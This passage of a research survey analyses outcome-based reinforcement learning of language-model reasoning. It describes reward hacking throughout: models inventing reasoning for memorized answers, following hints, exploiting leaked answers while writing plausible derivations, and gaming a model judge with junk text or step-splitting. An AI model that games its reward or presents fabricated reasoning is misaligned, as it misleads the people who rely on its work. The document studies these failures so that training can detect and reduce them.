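Emadi's analysis reaches soundness by a different assumption: for tasks that require a valid chain, it defines success as every step being valid. This excludes solutions that reach the correct answer through a flawed step, which an ordinary answer checker would accept. In the cube problem, multiplying and adding succeed equally often, so it would be impossible to tell from any number of final results which of the two steps is flawed.

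Most problems fall between these extremes, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for the cases in between. It considers a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, with training based only on the final outcome. The information that the reasoning must contain about which steps are correct is at least

uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty left after reasoning − uncertainty left if the step labels are known

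Suppose the outcome is initially as uncertain as a fair coin toss (1 bit), and the reasoning determines it. If the step labels would also determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 1 bit of information about the labels. If the labels would leave 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the minimum falls to 0.6 bits. The minimum is zero if the labels reveal nothing about the outcome, or if the model can predict the outcome from the input alone.

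## The objection that flawed steps can have the higher expected success

Outcome training credits a step with the current model's chance of success after taking it. That chance is sometimes higher after a flawed step than after a sound one, and training then favors the flawed step. Larger samples do not fix this, because they only bring the update closer to its average, which itself favors the flawed step.

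### When a flawed step gains on a sound one

Suppose a model has written a partial solution h and could continue with a sound step s or a flawed step f. The flawed step earns more credit each time the model takes it if

Q(h, f) > Q(h, s)

The *replicator rule* is a simple model of selection in which each option's share grows at a rate equal to its advantage. Under this rule, the difference in value is also the speed at which one step gains on the other:

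rate of change of log [ π(f | h) / π(s | h) ] = Q(h, f) − Q(h, s)

The plain policy gradient shifts probability in the same direction if the model has only these two options. With more options, a common step can temporarily gain probability relative to a rarer step with a higher value, as in the slow case that Chen and colleagues describe.

Q(h, s) is usually below 1 because the model may still make a mistake after a sound step. If the model always reached the correct answer after a sound step, Q(h, s) would be 1 and no flawed step could have a higher expected success. A flawed step can therefore have the higher value only when the model's later work is unreliable, but it can equal a sound step's value no matter how capable the model is.

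### Five ways for a flawed step to succeed

The success rates in this table are invented, but each pair of steps illustrates a different reason why a flaw may leave the success rate unchanged or even raise it.

| Case | Sound step | Success | Flawed step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answer | List the primes in order up to the 100th | 61% | "100 × ln 100 ≈ 460, and a small correction gives 541" | 95% |
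| Harmless error | 7 × 13 = 91, which is more than 80 | 99% | 7 × 13 = 93, which is more than 80 | 99% |
| Later repair | 24 × 5 = 120 | 85% | 24 × 5 = 100 | 93% |
| Lucky assumption | Derive which rectangle has the largest area | 93% | Assume it is a square | 99% |
| Sound route too hard | Derive a rule for counting domino tilings | 10% | Extend the pattern 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 60% |

The 100th prime is 541. A list of the first 100 primes has a 61% chance of being entirely right if each entry is independently 99.5% reliable. A model that has memorized the answer can skip the list and invent some working. The formula in the table is a real rough estimate, but it gives 460, and the only basis for changing that to 541 is the memorized answer.

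An error in a step can be harmless. If the problem is only to decide whether 7 × 13 is more than 80, miscalculating the product as 93 instead of 91 still leads to the right answer. The flawed and correct steps then have the same expected success, so training on final answers favors neither.

**Later repair.** The model is working out 24 × 15. After a correct line, it continues without checking and sometimes makes a mistake later. After a glaring mistake, it detects the error 95% of the time, starts again more carefully and succeeds in 98% of those attempts, for an overall success rate of 93%. Without this extra care, a repaired solution could at best match one that was right from the start.

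A solution that assumes without proof that the square has the largest area among rectangles with a perimeter of 20 m happens to get the right answer, 25 m². Proving the assumption would not change the answer, and each line of the proof would be another chance to make a mistake.

A flawed step can have the higher expected success when the sound route is too hard for the model. For example, a strip 2 squares wide and 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 squares long can be covered with dominoes in 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 ways, respectively. Each number from 3 on is the sum of the two before it, and extending this pattern without proving it gives the right answer for length 10, which is 89. This model can rarely finish a proof that the pattern continues.

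Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, describe why a hard route may never get started. If a response has probability p of reaching the right answer by valid reasoning, a group of G responses contains at least one such response with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G

Suppose 5% of responses to the domino problem attempt the proof and a tenth of those succeed, so p is 0.005. A group of eight then has a 4% chance of containing a successful proof, while on average more than four of the eight earn the reward by extending the pattern.

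When a group has no good response, Lu and colleagues give the model a report on its mistakes and let it try again. An answer checker would not trigger the second attempt here, because most groups contain many right answers. Their reward model compares the reasoning with a full reference solution, so it would trigger a second attempt if it rejected the pattern guesses.

### Flaws that spread without being useful

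In four of the five cases, the flaw itself raises the chance of success. The harmless error does not, but it can still become more common if it tends to appear in responses that succeed for other reasons.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this *trait hitchhiking*, and their paper of that name derives a general rule for it. A trait can be any property of a response, such as containing a certain kind of error. Let s be 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest, and let ω be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

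change in the trait's frequency = covariance of ω and s

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. It follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for any update. A trait becomes more common if the update favors the responses that have it, whether or not the trait helped them succeed.

Suppose 40% of responses use a method that succeeds 90% of the time, and half of these contain a harmless slip in notation. The other 60% use a method that succeeds 40% of the time, and 10% of these contain the slip. Responses with the slip succeed 78% of the time, and responses without it succeed 54% of the time. If training makes every response use the better method and changes nothing else, the share of responses with the slip rises from 26% to 50%.

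Soubki and colleagues produced this effect in a simulation with 512 problems and 16 possible responses to each. They gave some responses a trait that did not affect the reward. GRPO made the trait spread when it was more common among good responses and fade when it was less common among them. In a separate experiment, they trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. The covariance predicted the change in these features from one update to the next with a correlation of 0.98.

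The rule describes a single update. Soubki and colleagues note that it does not predict a whole training run, because the covariance changes as the model changes. The covariance for sound reasoning can even change sign.

### How sound reasoning can gain at first and then lose

A model answers one problem in three ways. In 30% of attempts it reasons soundly, though it may still slip at the end, and 80% of these attempts reach the correct answer. In 20% it recalls the answer and invents the reasoning, and 95% of these are correct. In the other 50% it makes errors in its reasoning, and 5% of these are correct by luck.

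Overall, flawed responses succeed (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) / 0.7 = 31% of the time, compared with 80% for sound ones. The logical coherence assumption therefore holds by a wide margin at the start.

Under the replicator rule with fixed success rates, the three shares at time t are proportional to

sound: 0.3 × e^(0.8t)

recalled: 0.2 × e^(0.95t)

plain errors: 0.5 × e^(0.05t)

The sound share grows as long as the overall success rate is below 0.8, the rate for sound reasoning. Recalled answers exceed that rate by 0.15 and plain errors fall short of it by 0.75, so the sound share peaks when recalled answers are five times as common as plain errors. This happens at t = ln(12.5)/0.9, or about 2.8.

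| Time | Sound | Recalled | Plain errors | Overall success | Right answers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 46% | 53% |
| 1 | 39% | 30% | 31% | 61% | 51% |
| 2.8 | 45% | 46% | 9% | 80% | 45% |
| 5 | 41% | 58% | 2% | 87% | 37% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 91% | 22% |
| 20 | 7% | 93% | 0% | 94% | 6% |

The ratio of sound to recalled responses is 1.5 × e^(−0.15t), so it falls from the first update. The share of sound responses still rises early on, but only because plain errors shrink faster than recalled answers grow. When that share peaks, flawed responses succeed exactly as often as sound ones. After the peak they succeed more often, so the logical coherence assumption is false.

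The reward improves steadily and sound reasoning spreads, but the last column shows that a right answer becomes a weaker sign of sound reasoning at every stage.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model would slow the takeover. The best policy under a penalty of strength λ has the same shares as this calculation at t = 1/λ, by Chen and colleagues' formula. Keeping sound reasoning at its peak share would take a λ of about 0.36, some 360 times the value they call typical, and would hold the success rate at 80%.

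This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that sound reasoning keeps failing 20% of the time. If training made the model careful enough for sound reasoning to succeed more than 95% of the time, sound reasoning would have the higher expected success. The second is the looser definition of "sound," which allows a slip at the end. Under Wen and colleagues' strict definition, recalled answers could not have a higher expected success than sound chains. But a model cannot choose to write a chain without slips; at the start of the problem, it can only choose between working the answer out, with an expected success of 0.8, and recalling it, with an expected success of 0.95.

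### Flawed routes to right answers in one trained model

Real examples come from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, a study of a 4-billion-parameter model trained with outcome rewards. Four annotators examined its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and, with some automated help, sorted the flaws behind its right answers into six types:

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
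|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writing x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
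| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value matters | 15 |

Three of the types (neglected preconditions, overgeneralization and unverified assumptions) account for 73 of the 131 flaws. In these, the model relied on something true that it had not justified. A teacher might accept many of them in homework but would reject them in a proof, so how much flawed reasoning one finds depends heavily on the grading standard. The counts also do not show that training caused the flaws, since they come from a single model at a single point in time.

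One solution contains three of the types. The problem is to find all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation. The model tries two simple pairs, and both fail. It then writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, checks the equation only for n = 1, and gives this pair as the only solution. It also calculates f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, but this error doesn't affect the final answer. A sound solution would have to prove that no other pair works, and the answer checker gives no extra reward for that proof.

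The researchers also tested whether the model could find answers without reasoning. They made it give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates. Depending on the benchmark, the correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems. On the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a random set of 64 would include the correct one 6.4% of the time.

The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had written a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw. The researchers consider memorization during pretraining a likely contributor. They argue that the problems are too hard for the model to solve directly and that the range of possible answers is too wide for lucky guessing. The comparison involves few miracle steps, and a correct answer among 64 candidates is not necessarily the one the model would give. Still, one would expect this pattern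 if the model had sometimes memorized the answer and filled in steps to reach it.

Larger models had the problem too. The researchers picked 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They then examined how leading models of 2025 handled them:

| Model | Flawed solutions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4 of 29 | 14% |
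| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

These questions were a deliberately hard test, chosen because another model had already reached the right answer by a flawed route. The rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary problems. On these questions, the stronger models often avoided such routes, but none avoided them every time.

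### Training that selects a shortcut

Researchers can test whether training selects a shortcut by building one into the problems and controlling how well it works. Soubki and colleagues gave a half-billion-parameter model four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, along with a hint that "another person" had suggested one of the options. The model had to reply with a single letter, and the reward depended only on whether that letter was right.

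In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 updates, the researchers tested each model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For the models from the 10% and 25% runs, and for a model trained without hints, changing the hint had almost no effect on the answers.

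Following a hint succeeds exactly as often as the hint is right, so under the condition on step values, the habit should spread when hints are more reliable than the model's own arithmetic. It spread even though the hints were wrong half the time, which fits the condition if the small model, answering without any working, got fewer than half of the questions right by itself. But the experiment involves no written reasoning, so it shows selection between ways of choosing an answer, not between steps in a solution.

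Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did require reasoning in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. In one experiment, they used each mathematics problem's correct answer as its problem number and trained models with GRPO. The models learned to use the number while still writing out what looked like a solution. They earned more reward than models trained on the same kind of problem without the leak, but did badly when the number was missing or misleading. The higher reward is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the researchers kept training until the models using the shortcut had overtaken the normally trained ones. A leak that is always right is also far more helpful than anything in a carefully prepared dataset.

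Zhang and colleagues got a more informative result by estimating a model's confidence in its final answer after each step. Confidence was high almost from the beginning when the model was using the leak, but otherwise rose gradually. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a detector based on this difference reached an F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.62 for a language model that read only the written reasoning.

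Reading the steps can therefore miss part of the problem. A model that already has the answer may write a valid derivation for it. Each step would then be sound, even though the model did not get the answer that way and might not solve a similar problem without a leaked answer.

### Step labels that put errors in the wrong place

A process reward could in principle correct a preference for flawed steps, but not if its labels come from the same success rates. One inexpensive labeling method samples repeated completions after each step and identifies the error as the first step after which they all fail.

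Suppose a solution goes wrong at step 3. The model still recovers 40% of the time after that step, 20% of the time after step 4, and never after step 5. With eight completions from each step, this method marks step 3, the actual mistake, less than 2% of the time, step 4 about 17% of the time, and step 5 about 82% of the time.

It also counts a sound step as an error if the step is so hard to follow up that all eight completions fail. When the model can finish only 5% of the time after a sound step, this happens in 66% of cases.

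Sampling more completions makes the method less likely to reject a sound step, but also less likely to catch a flawed one. With 64 completions, it wrongly marks the difficult sound step only 4% of the time, but it essentially never catches the mistake at step 3, because some completion is almost certain to recover. Extra sampling only improves the estimate of the chance of success. The warning in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that correct answers do not guarantee correct reasoning applies to these labels too, since they depend only on whether final answers are correct.

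### The reply that sound methods work on more problems

Defenders of outcome rewards can answer that the examples so far each involve a single problem. Training on a large collection of problems should reinforce a sound method far more often than a remembered answer, because the method helps with many of them and the answer with only one.

The three-way example can be extended to test this. Suppose the model remembers the answers to a fraction m of the training problems. Answering from memory succeeds 95% of the time on those and 5% of the time on the rest, while sound reasoning succeeds 80% of the time on all of them. If the model had to adopt one habit for every problem, answering from memory would win only if

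0.95m + 0.05(1 − m) > 0.8

which requires m to be above 83%. With a large and unfamiliar set of problems, sound reasoning wins easily. Going over the same problems many times weakens the reply, because the model can learn their answers along the way.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. This supports the reply insofar as sound reasoning works across many environments and the flawed alternatives do not.

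That can fail in two ways. First, a model need not adopt a single habit. If it can tell which answers it remembers, it can recall those and reason about the rest. It then reasons soundly on unfamiliar problems but still invents its reasoning on familiar ones. The early confidence that Zhang and colleagues measured suggests that models carry some signal of already having an answer.

What the model learns on other problems can counteract this, but perhaps only for a while. In the three-way example, recalled answers grow faster than sound reasoning by 0.15. If reinforcement from other problems adds more than 0.15 to the growth of sound reasoning on this one, sound reasoning grows faster instead. But once the model has mastered those other problems, the advantages there shrink toward zero and add less to sound reasoning here, so recalled answers can start gaining again.

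The second is that some shortcuts are general too. Following hints worked on every kind of arithmetic question Soubki and colleagues used, and reading the answer off the problem number worked on all of Zhang and colleagues' training problems. Apollo Research's own example of a strategy that varied training favors is seeking reward, which is general but isn't a way of reasoning soundly about mathematics. Varied training favors sound reasoning only if it includes enough problems on which the shortcut fails.

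How many problems the shortcut must fail on before derivation succeeds more often overall depends on how much the shortcut gains on the rest. In the earlier problem of finding the rectangle with the largest area, assuming a square succeeds 99% of the time and deriving the answer succeeds 93% of the time. Suppose some problems instead have a wall along one side and 20 m of fence for the other three. The best rectangle is then 5 m by 10 m, with an area of 50 m², while a square gives only about 44 m². If the derivation still succeeds 93% of the time, it succeeds more often overall once walls appear in more than about 6% of the problems. However, a model that learns to check for a wall first can still assume a square when there is none.

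## Whether the average holds in the samples a training run has

Training estimates the average update from only a few responses to each problem, so a critic can accept the policy gradient identity and still doubt that it helps much in practice.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, made this objection in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). In his example, three attempts at a mathematics problem reach the right answer and 97 do not. Training then makes every token in the three successful attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields a single number, which training applies to everything the model wrote. A person would instead review the solution and consider which parts had gone well. Karpathy still thinks reinforcement learning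 is better than the pure imitation that came before it.

### What the failed attempts contribute

Karpathy's description fits the three successful attempts, but GRPO also trains on the other 97. With three right answers in 100, each right response has an advantage of about +5.69 and each wrong one about −0.176. Suppose one right response and 40 wrong ones take the same wrong step at the same point. The total push on that step is 5.69 − 40 × 0.176 = −1.35, so training makes it less likely even though one successful response contains it. Training would make the step more likely only if at most 32 wrong responses took it, in which case responses with that step would have succeeded at least as often as the model's average of 3%.

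This reply holds only if the wrong turn also appears in failed attempts. If only one response in the group takes that turn, and that response succeeds, nothing offsets the +5.69. With enough samples, other responses would take the same turn and mostly fail, so the dispute is largely about how many samples are enough.

### How many samples it takes

Suppose the model succeeds 55% of the time after one step and 45% after another. A single outcome with success rate Q has a variance of Q(1 − Q), which is 0.2475 for both steps. With n samples of each, the standard error of the difference between the two observed success rates is

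√( (0.2475 + 0.2475) / n )

A common rule of thumb treats a difference as real once it is twice its standard error. The true difference here is 0.10, so the standard error has to fall to 0.05, and n must be 0.495 / 0.0025 = 198. It therefore takes about 200 samples of each step to tell them apart. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Success rates after the two steps | Samples of each step |
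|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | about 6 |
| 55% and 45% | about 200 |
| 51% and 49% | about 5,000 |

A single GRPO group is far too small for the middle case. If a group of 16 contains eight samples of each step, the better step has more successes 56% of the time, the same number 18% of the time, and fewer 26% of the time.

However, training combines evidence from many groups. Each update is small, and the errors of different updates partly cancel. Over k groups, the effect of the true difference grows in proportion to k, while the noise grows only as √k. Together, 25 groups like this one contain 200 samples of each step, and the effect is then twice the noise. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million responses, which is plenty for choices that come up often.

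Most choices in a long solution rarely recur in exactly the same form. If the model picks between two equally likely steps on every line, there are 1,024 possible partial solutions after ten lines. Collecting 200 samples of each next step from one of them would take about 410,000 responses to the same problem. Sullivan and Koller found that responses in a group very often share a prefix, but this helps mainly with early steps because a prefix starts at the beginning of the response.

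### Noise and the length of a response

*AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) explains that treating each token as a separate action is no noisier than treating the whole response as one action, correcting what Jang had said on a podcast. If the only reward comes at the end, the two views give the same formula, because every token gets the final reward either way. If tokens have their own rewards, the token-by-token version is less noisy, because it leaves out rewards that came before each token, which that token could not have affected.

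Length matters in both versions. Write R for the final reward and Sₜ for ∇ log π at token t. The variance of the update from one response is then

Var( sum of R × Sₜ ) = sum of Var(R × Sₜ) + 2 × sum over pairs of Cov(R × Sᵢ, R × Sⱼ)

For a response of 1,000 tokens, the total variance includes 1,000 individual variances and 499,500 covariances, one for each pair of tokens. If the covariances are all positive and similar in size, doubling the length roughly quadruples the total variance. Jang presents this as the worst case. By the baseline argument, a pair's covariance is zero when the later token doesn't affect the chance of success, so the variance should grow closer to linearly with length in a response where only a few tokens matter.

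A single step is harder to credit in a longer solution because later steps can weaken its effect on the answer, as in Emadi's bounds, and halving the gap between two steps' success rates quadruples the samples needed to detect it. The noise in a step's success rate does not grow with length, since the variance of a 0 or 1 outcome is never above 0.25.

### Learning without exact repeats

The calculation for rare prefixes assumes that evidence about a step comes only from that exact position. That would be true if the model kept a separate table of probabilities for each partial solution. In a neural network, the same parameters determine the probabilities after every partial solution, so the outcome of one solution also changes the probabilities in others.

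Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, examine how this works for individual tokens. For a small update, the change in the log-probability of token j is approximately proportional to

sum over all tokens k in the batch of Aₖ × (gⱼ · gₖ)

Here Aₖ is the advantage of the response that contains token k, and gₖ is the direction that makes token k more likely. The product gⱼ · gₖ measures how much an update for one token also moves the other. Looking only at the network's last layer, the product for two occurrences of the same token is the similarity of the model's internal states at the two positions, multiplied by

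(1 − πⱼ) × (1 − πₖ)

where πⱼ and πₖ are the token's probabilities at those positions. If both probabilities are 0.5, this factor is 0.25. If both are 0.95, it is 0.0025, a hundred times smaller. Different tokens usually affect each other little. Evidence therefore passes mainly between places where the model was unsure and wrote the same token.

Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from an update and measured how another token's probability changed. Random tokens had raised that probability in about half of cases, as expected by chance, while uncertain occurrences of the same token had raised it in about three quarters.

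Cheng and colleagues also found that nearly half of all tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's advantage. Tokens in right and wrong responses were about equally likely to become more probable. So in practice, training does not raise the probability of every token in a successful response. When they trained on right responses alone, which is closer to what Karpathy describes, most of this pattern disappeared, and the gains went largely to formatting and template tokens. Their explanation is that tokens common to right and wrong responses receive opposing pushes that cancel, while tokens more typical of right responses keep their gains.

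They then estimated token values by sampling completions. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely led to right answers more often than tokens it had made less likely, whether the response they came from was right or wrong. This is the best evidence here that the credit is still useful despite the noise. But it measures how often tokens lead to right answers, not whether the reasoning is sound. The sharing could also mislead, because an outcome can make a token more likely in a context where it is a mistake.

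The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning often brings strong gains within ten updates, even though an outcome of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information. It argues that this bit measures what matters, which is success at the task. Imitating the model's own successful responses gives a signal on every token, but most of that signal is about incidental wording, and imitation works less well. The essay adds that a few bits are enough only because pretraining has already brought the model close to the desired behavior.

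### How often the reward has the wrong sign for a step

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured the problem Karpathy describes. They sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, an open model, to mathematics training problems and had a language model judge each step. The judge marked 18.2% of the steps wrong in responses with right answers and 49.9% of the steps correct in responses with wrong answers. The researchers conclude that a single reward for the whole response misleads training about a substantial fraction of steps, 38% by their counts.

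That is a fact about single samples. In the earlier example with success rates of 80% and 30%, a quarter of the samples also favored the flawed step, but the average did not. To see which way an average might go, one has to ask how often each kind of step ended up in a successful response:

| Judgment of the step | In right-answer responses | In wrong-answer responses | Share in right-answer responses |
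|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,578 | 1,622 | 49% |
| Wrong | 350 | 1,630 | 18% |

Correct steps were much more likely than wrong ones to belong to a rewarded response. This is evidence that rewarding final answers credits sound steps on average, although the same data seem to count against it.

The counts don't prove that the average holds either, because they combine easy and hard problems. Imagine an easy problem with 90 correct and 10 wrong steps, where 80% of each kind belong to responses with the right answer, and a hard problem with 50 correct and 50 wrong steps, where 10% of each kind do. Correct steps have no advantage on either problem, but when the two are combined, 55% of correct steps and 22% of wrong ones belong to responses with the right answer. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so a gap produced by combining problems would not help it. A real test would compare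 sound and flawed continuations of the same partial solution.

### Better estimates from outcomes alone

One way to reduce noise is to complete the same partial solution several times. VinePPO, a variant of PPO, does this at intermediate steps and credits each step with the change in the share of completions that succeed, as does the process reward that Singh and colleagues tested. When the chance of success is near 50%, averaging ten completions reduces the standard deviation of the estimate to about 0.16, from 0.5 with a single completion.

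In VinePPO's experiments on reasoning tasks, ordinary PPO's value network was barely better than chance at ranking candidate steps. VinePPO's extra sampling made each round of training slower, but VinePPO passed the other methods' best performance in fewer updates and less total time. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy. *SSVPO* (2026) instead measures a step's contribution by rearranging the steps into alternative chains, and reports better results than GRPO and VinePPO on seven benchmarks.

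*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* concentrates the extra samples on failed responses. For each problem, the model writes four ordinary responses, then four continuations from a reset point inside a failed one. Each group of four has its own average, and the continuations change only the text after the reset point. One version, RRPO, picks the reset point at random, while the other, SRPO, asks the model to find its own first mistake and resets to just before it.

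In theory, choosing the reset point carefully could help because most partial solutions may offer little room for improvement. If only 10% offer much room, a method that could identify them would need about a hundredth as many samples to get the paper's guarantee. In a coding experiment, only about half of SRPO's estimated reset points were at or before the mistake that a stronger model identified. From those points, at least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the reset came too late and kept the mistake.

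On 383 medium-difficulty coding problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster, while random resets did no better than GRPO. Training and testing used the same problems but different unit tests. The results from training on 400 olympiad mathematics problems are harder to interpret. SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, including three of these four:

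| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| StrategyQA | 71.4% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 74.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8% | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Physics | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |

No reset method outperformed the untrained model on the kind of problem used for training. The large gains were in other subjects, and the physics scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for SRPO. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from more accurate credit for reasoning steps.

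These methods reduce noise but still give credit only for the outcome. SRPO has the model judge its reasoning only in failed responses, and only to decide where to sample, so a solution with flawed reasoning but a correct answer never triggers a reset.

### Adding judgments of the steps

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 incorrect responses and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the steps before the error made up 34% of the solution. Their method, VPPO, changes what earns credit by using a process reward model to find the first wrong step in an incorrect response and giving the text before it a reward of 0.5. The process reward here is meant to score soundness, since Liu and colleagues chose its threshold by how well it located first errors on ProcessBench.

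Suppose every response in a group is wrong, but the first 40% of each is correct. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing because every reward is zero. VPPO gives each token in the correct opening a reward of 0.5 and the rest zero, so the average is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The correct opening then has an advantage of +0.3 and the rest −0.2, so training reinforces the opening even if the model never reaches a correct answer.

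Liu and colleagues argue that such openings are valuable in their own right. On 8 of 30 competition problems, all 32 attempts from scratch failed, but at least one continuation from a correct opening succeeded. This comparison favors the openings, because sampling 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings allows up to 1,024 further attempts. A model with a constant 0.2% chance of success per attempt would have a 6% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts and an 87% chance in 1,024.

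The training results are a fairer test. VPPO's average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks was 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points higher than GRPO's for each of three models. For the smallest base model, VPPO averaged 35.4% and GRPO 33.7%.

Rewarding steps that a model judges to be correct brings a risk that more sampling cannot remove, which is that the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge. Karpathy recalls a model that learned to end its solutions with "dhdhdhdh", and the language model grading them gave them perfect scores. A milder version of this problem occurred with VPPO. When the whole correct opening was rewarded, the model began splitting its work into many small steps, which put more of the text before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by leaving the last part of the opening unrewarded. They also tested an earlier method that adds the average step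 score to the final reward, and it did worse than plain GRPO on all three models.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* distinguishes variance, which more data and computation can average out, from bias, which they cannot. Its argument assumes that the reward measures exactly what one wants. Outcome rewards satisfy that assumption if the aim is right answers, and a fallible step judge may then introduce bias. But if the aim is sound reasoning, outcome rewards are biased wherever flawed steps lead to right answers more often than sound ones, and a step judge could reduce that bias.

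VPPO does so only for failed responses, so a solution with flawed steps and a correct answer keeps its full reward. Xie and colleagues also judge the steps of successful responses. They give a language model a checklist for each problem and add a separate score for each step to the usual outcome advantage. Such a method could give response B's addition in the cube problem less credit than response A's multiplication, if the checklist covers the error and the judge detects it.

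## Whether reasoning became sounder in actual training runs

In 2022, before outcome rewards became a standard way to train language models, Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind right answers. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The outcome-trained version wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate solutions with the right final answer. The process-trained version learned to imitate solutions written by people. The third version imitated people's solutions first and then went through outcome training. Annotators then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions from each version that had reached the right answer.

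| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of people's solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The first two models made almost the same number of final-answer errors, but the outcome-trained model's right answers contained a wrong step nearly twice as often as the other model's. The rates are uncertain because annotators often disagreed. Counting only errors that both annotators marked gives 7.9% for the outcome-trained model and 4.8% for the other, while counting errors that either one marked gives 31.7% and 18.0%.

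The last two rows show one model before and after outcome training. Its accuracy rose, and the small increase in wrong steps was not statistically significant. The share of all problems it solved with fully sound reasoning rose from about 69% to 70%, although a slightly smaller share of its right answers had sound reasoning.

Another result was more favorable to outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues trained a separate scorer to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. When they used the scorer to choose solutions for the model to imitate, the share of right answers reached with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warn that mathematics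 is probably a favorable case, because wrong steps in it seldom lead to right answers.

### A stricter count of successes

The main evidence that outcome rewards improve reasoning comes from Wen and colleagues, who tested their theorem's prediction on a larger scale with a language model as the judge. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model trained only to predict text, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after outcome training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

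Researchers often compare such models by *pass@K*, the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. The base model caught up with the trained one on this measure as K grew, and sometimes overtook it. Some researchers conclude that outcome training only reduces the number of attempts a model needs to find solutions it could already find.

Wen and colleagues object that a model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. A flawed method that succeeds in only 0.5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and a judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, accepts its reasoning. The judge checked each solution several times, and the researchers compared the results of accepting a solution when any check passed, when most passed,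 and when all passed.

On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model scored clearly higher than the base model on this measure for every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized their answers. On Math-500 and AMC23, the benefit was less apparent because the base model soon found sound solutions too. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

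A large K also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. In the example above, suppose the judge wrongly accepts one in ten of the lucky solutions. The flawed method then passes in 0.05% of attempts, and the chance that it passes at least once in 1,024 attempts is still 40%. Requiring several checks to agree helps only if the judge doesn't repeat its mistake.

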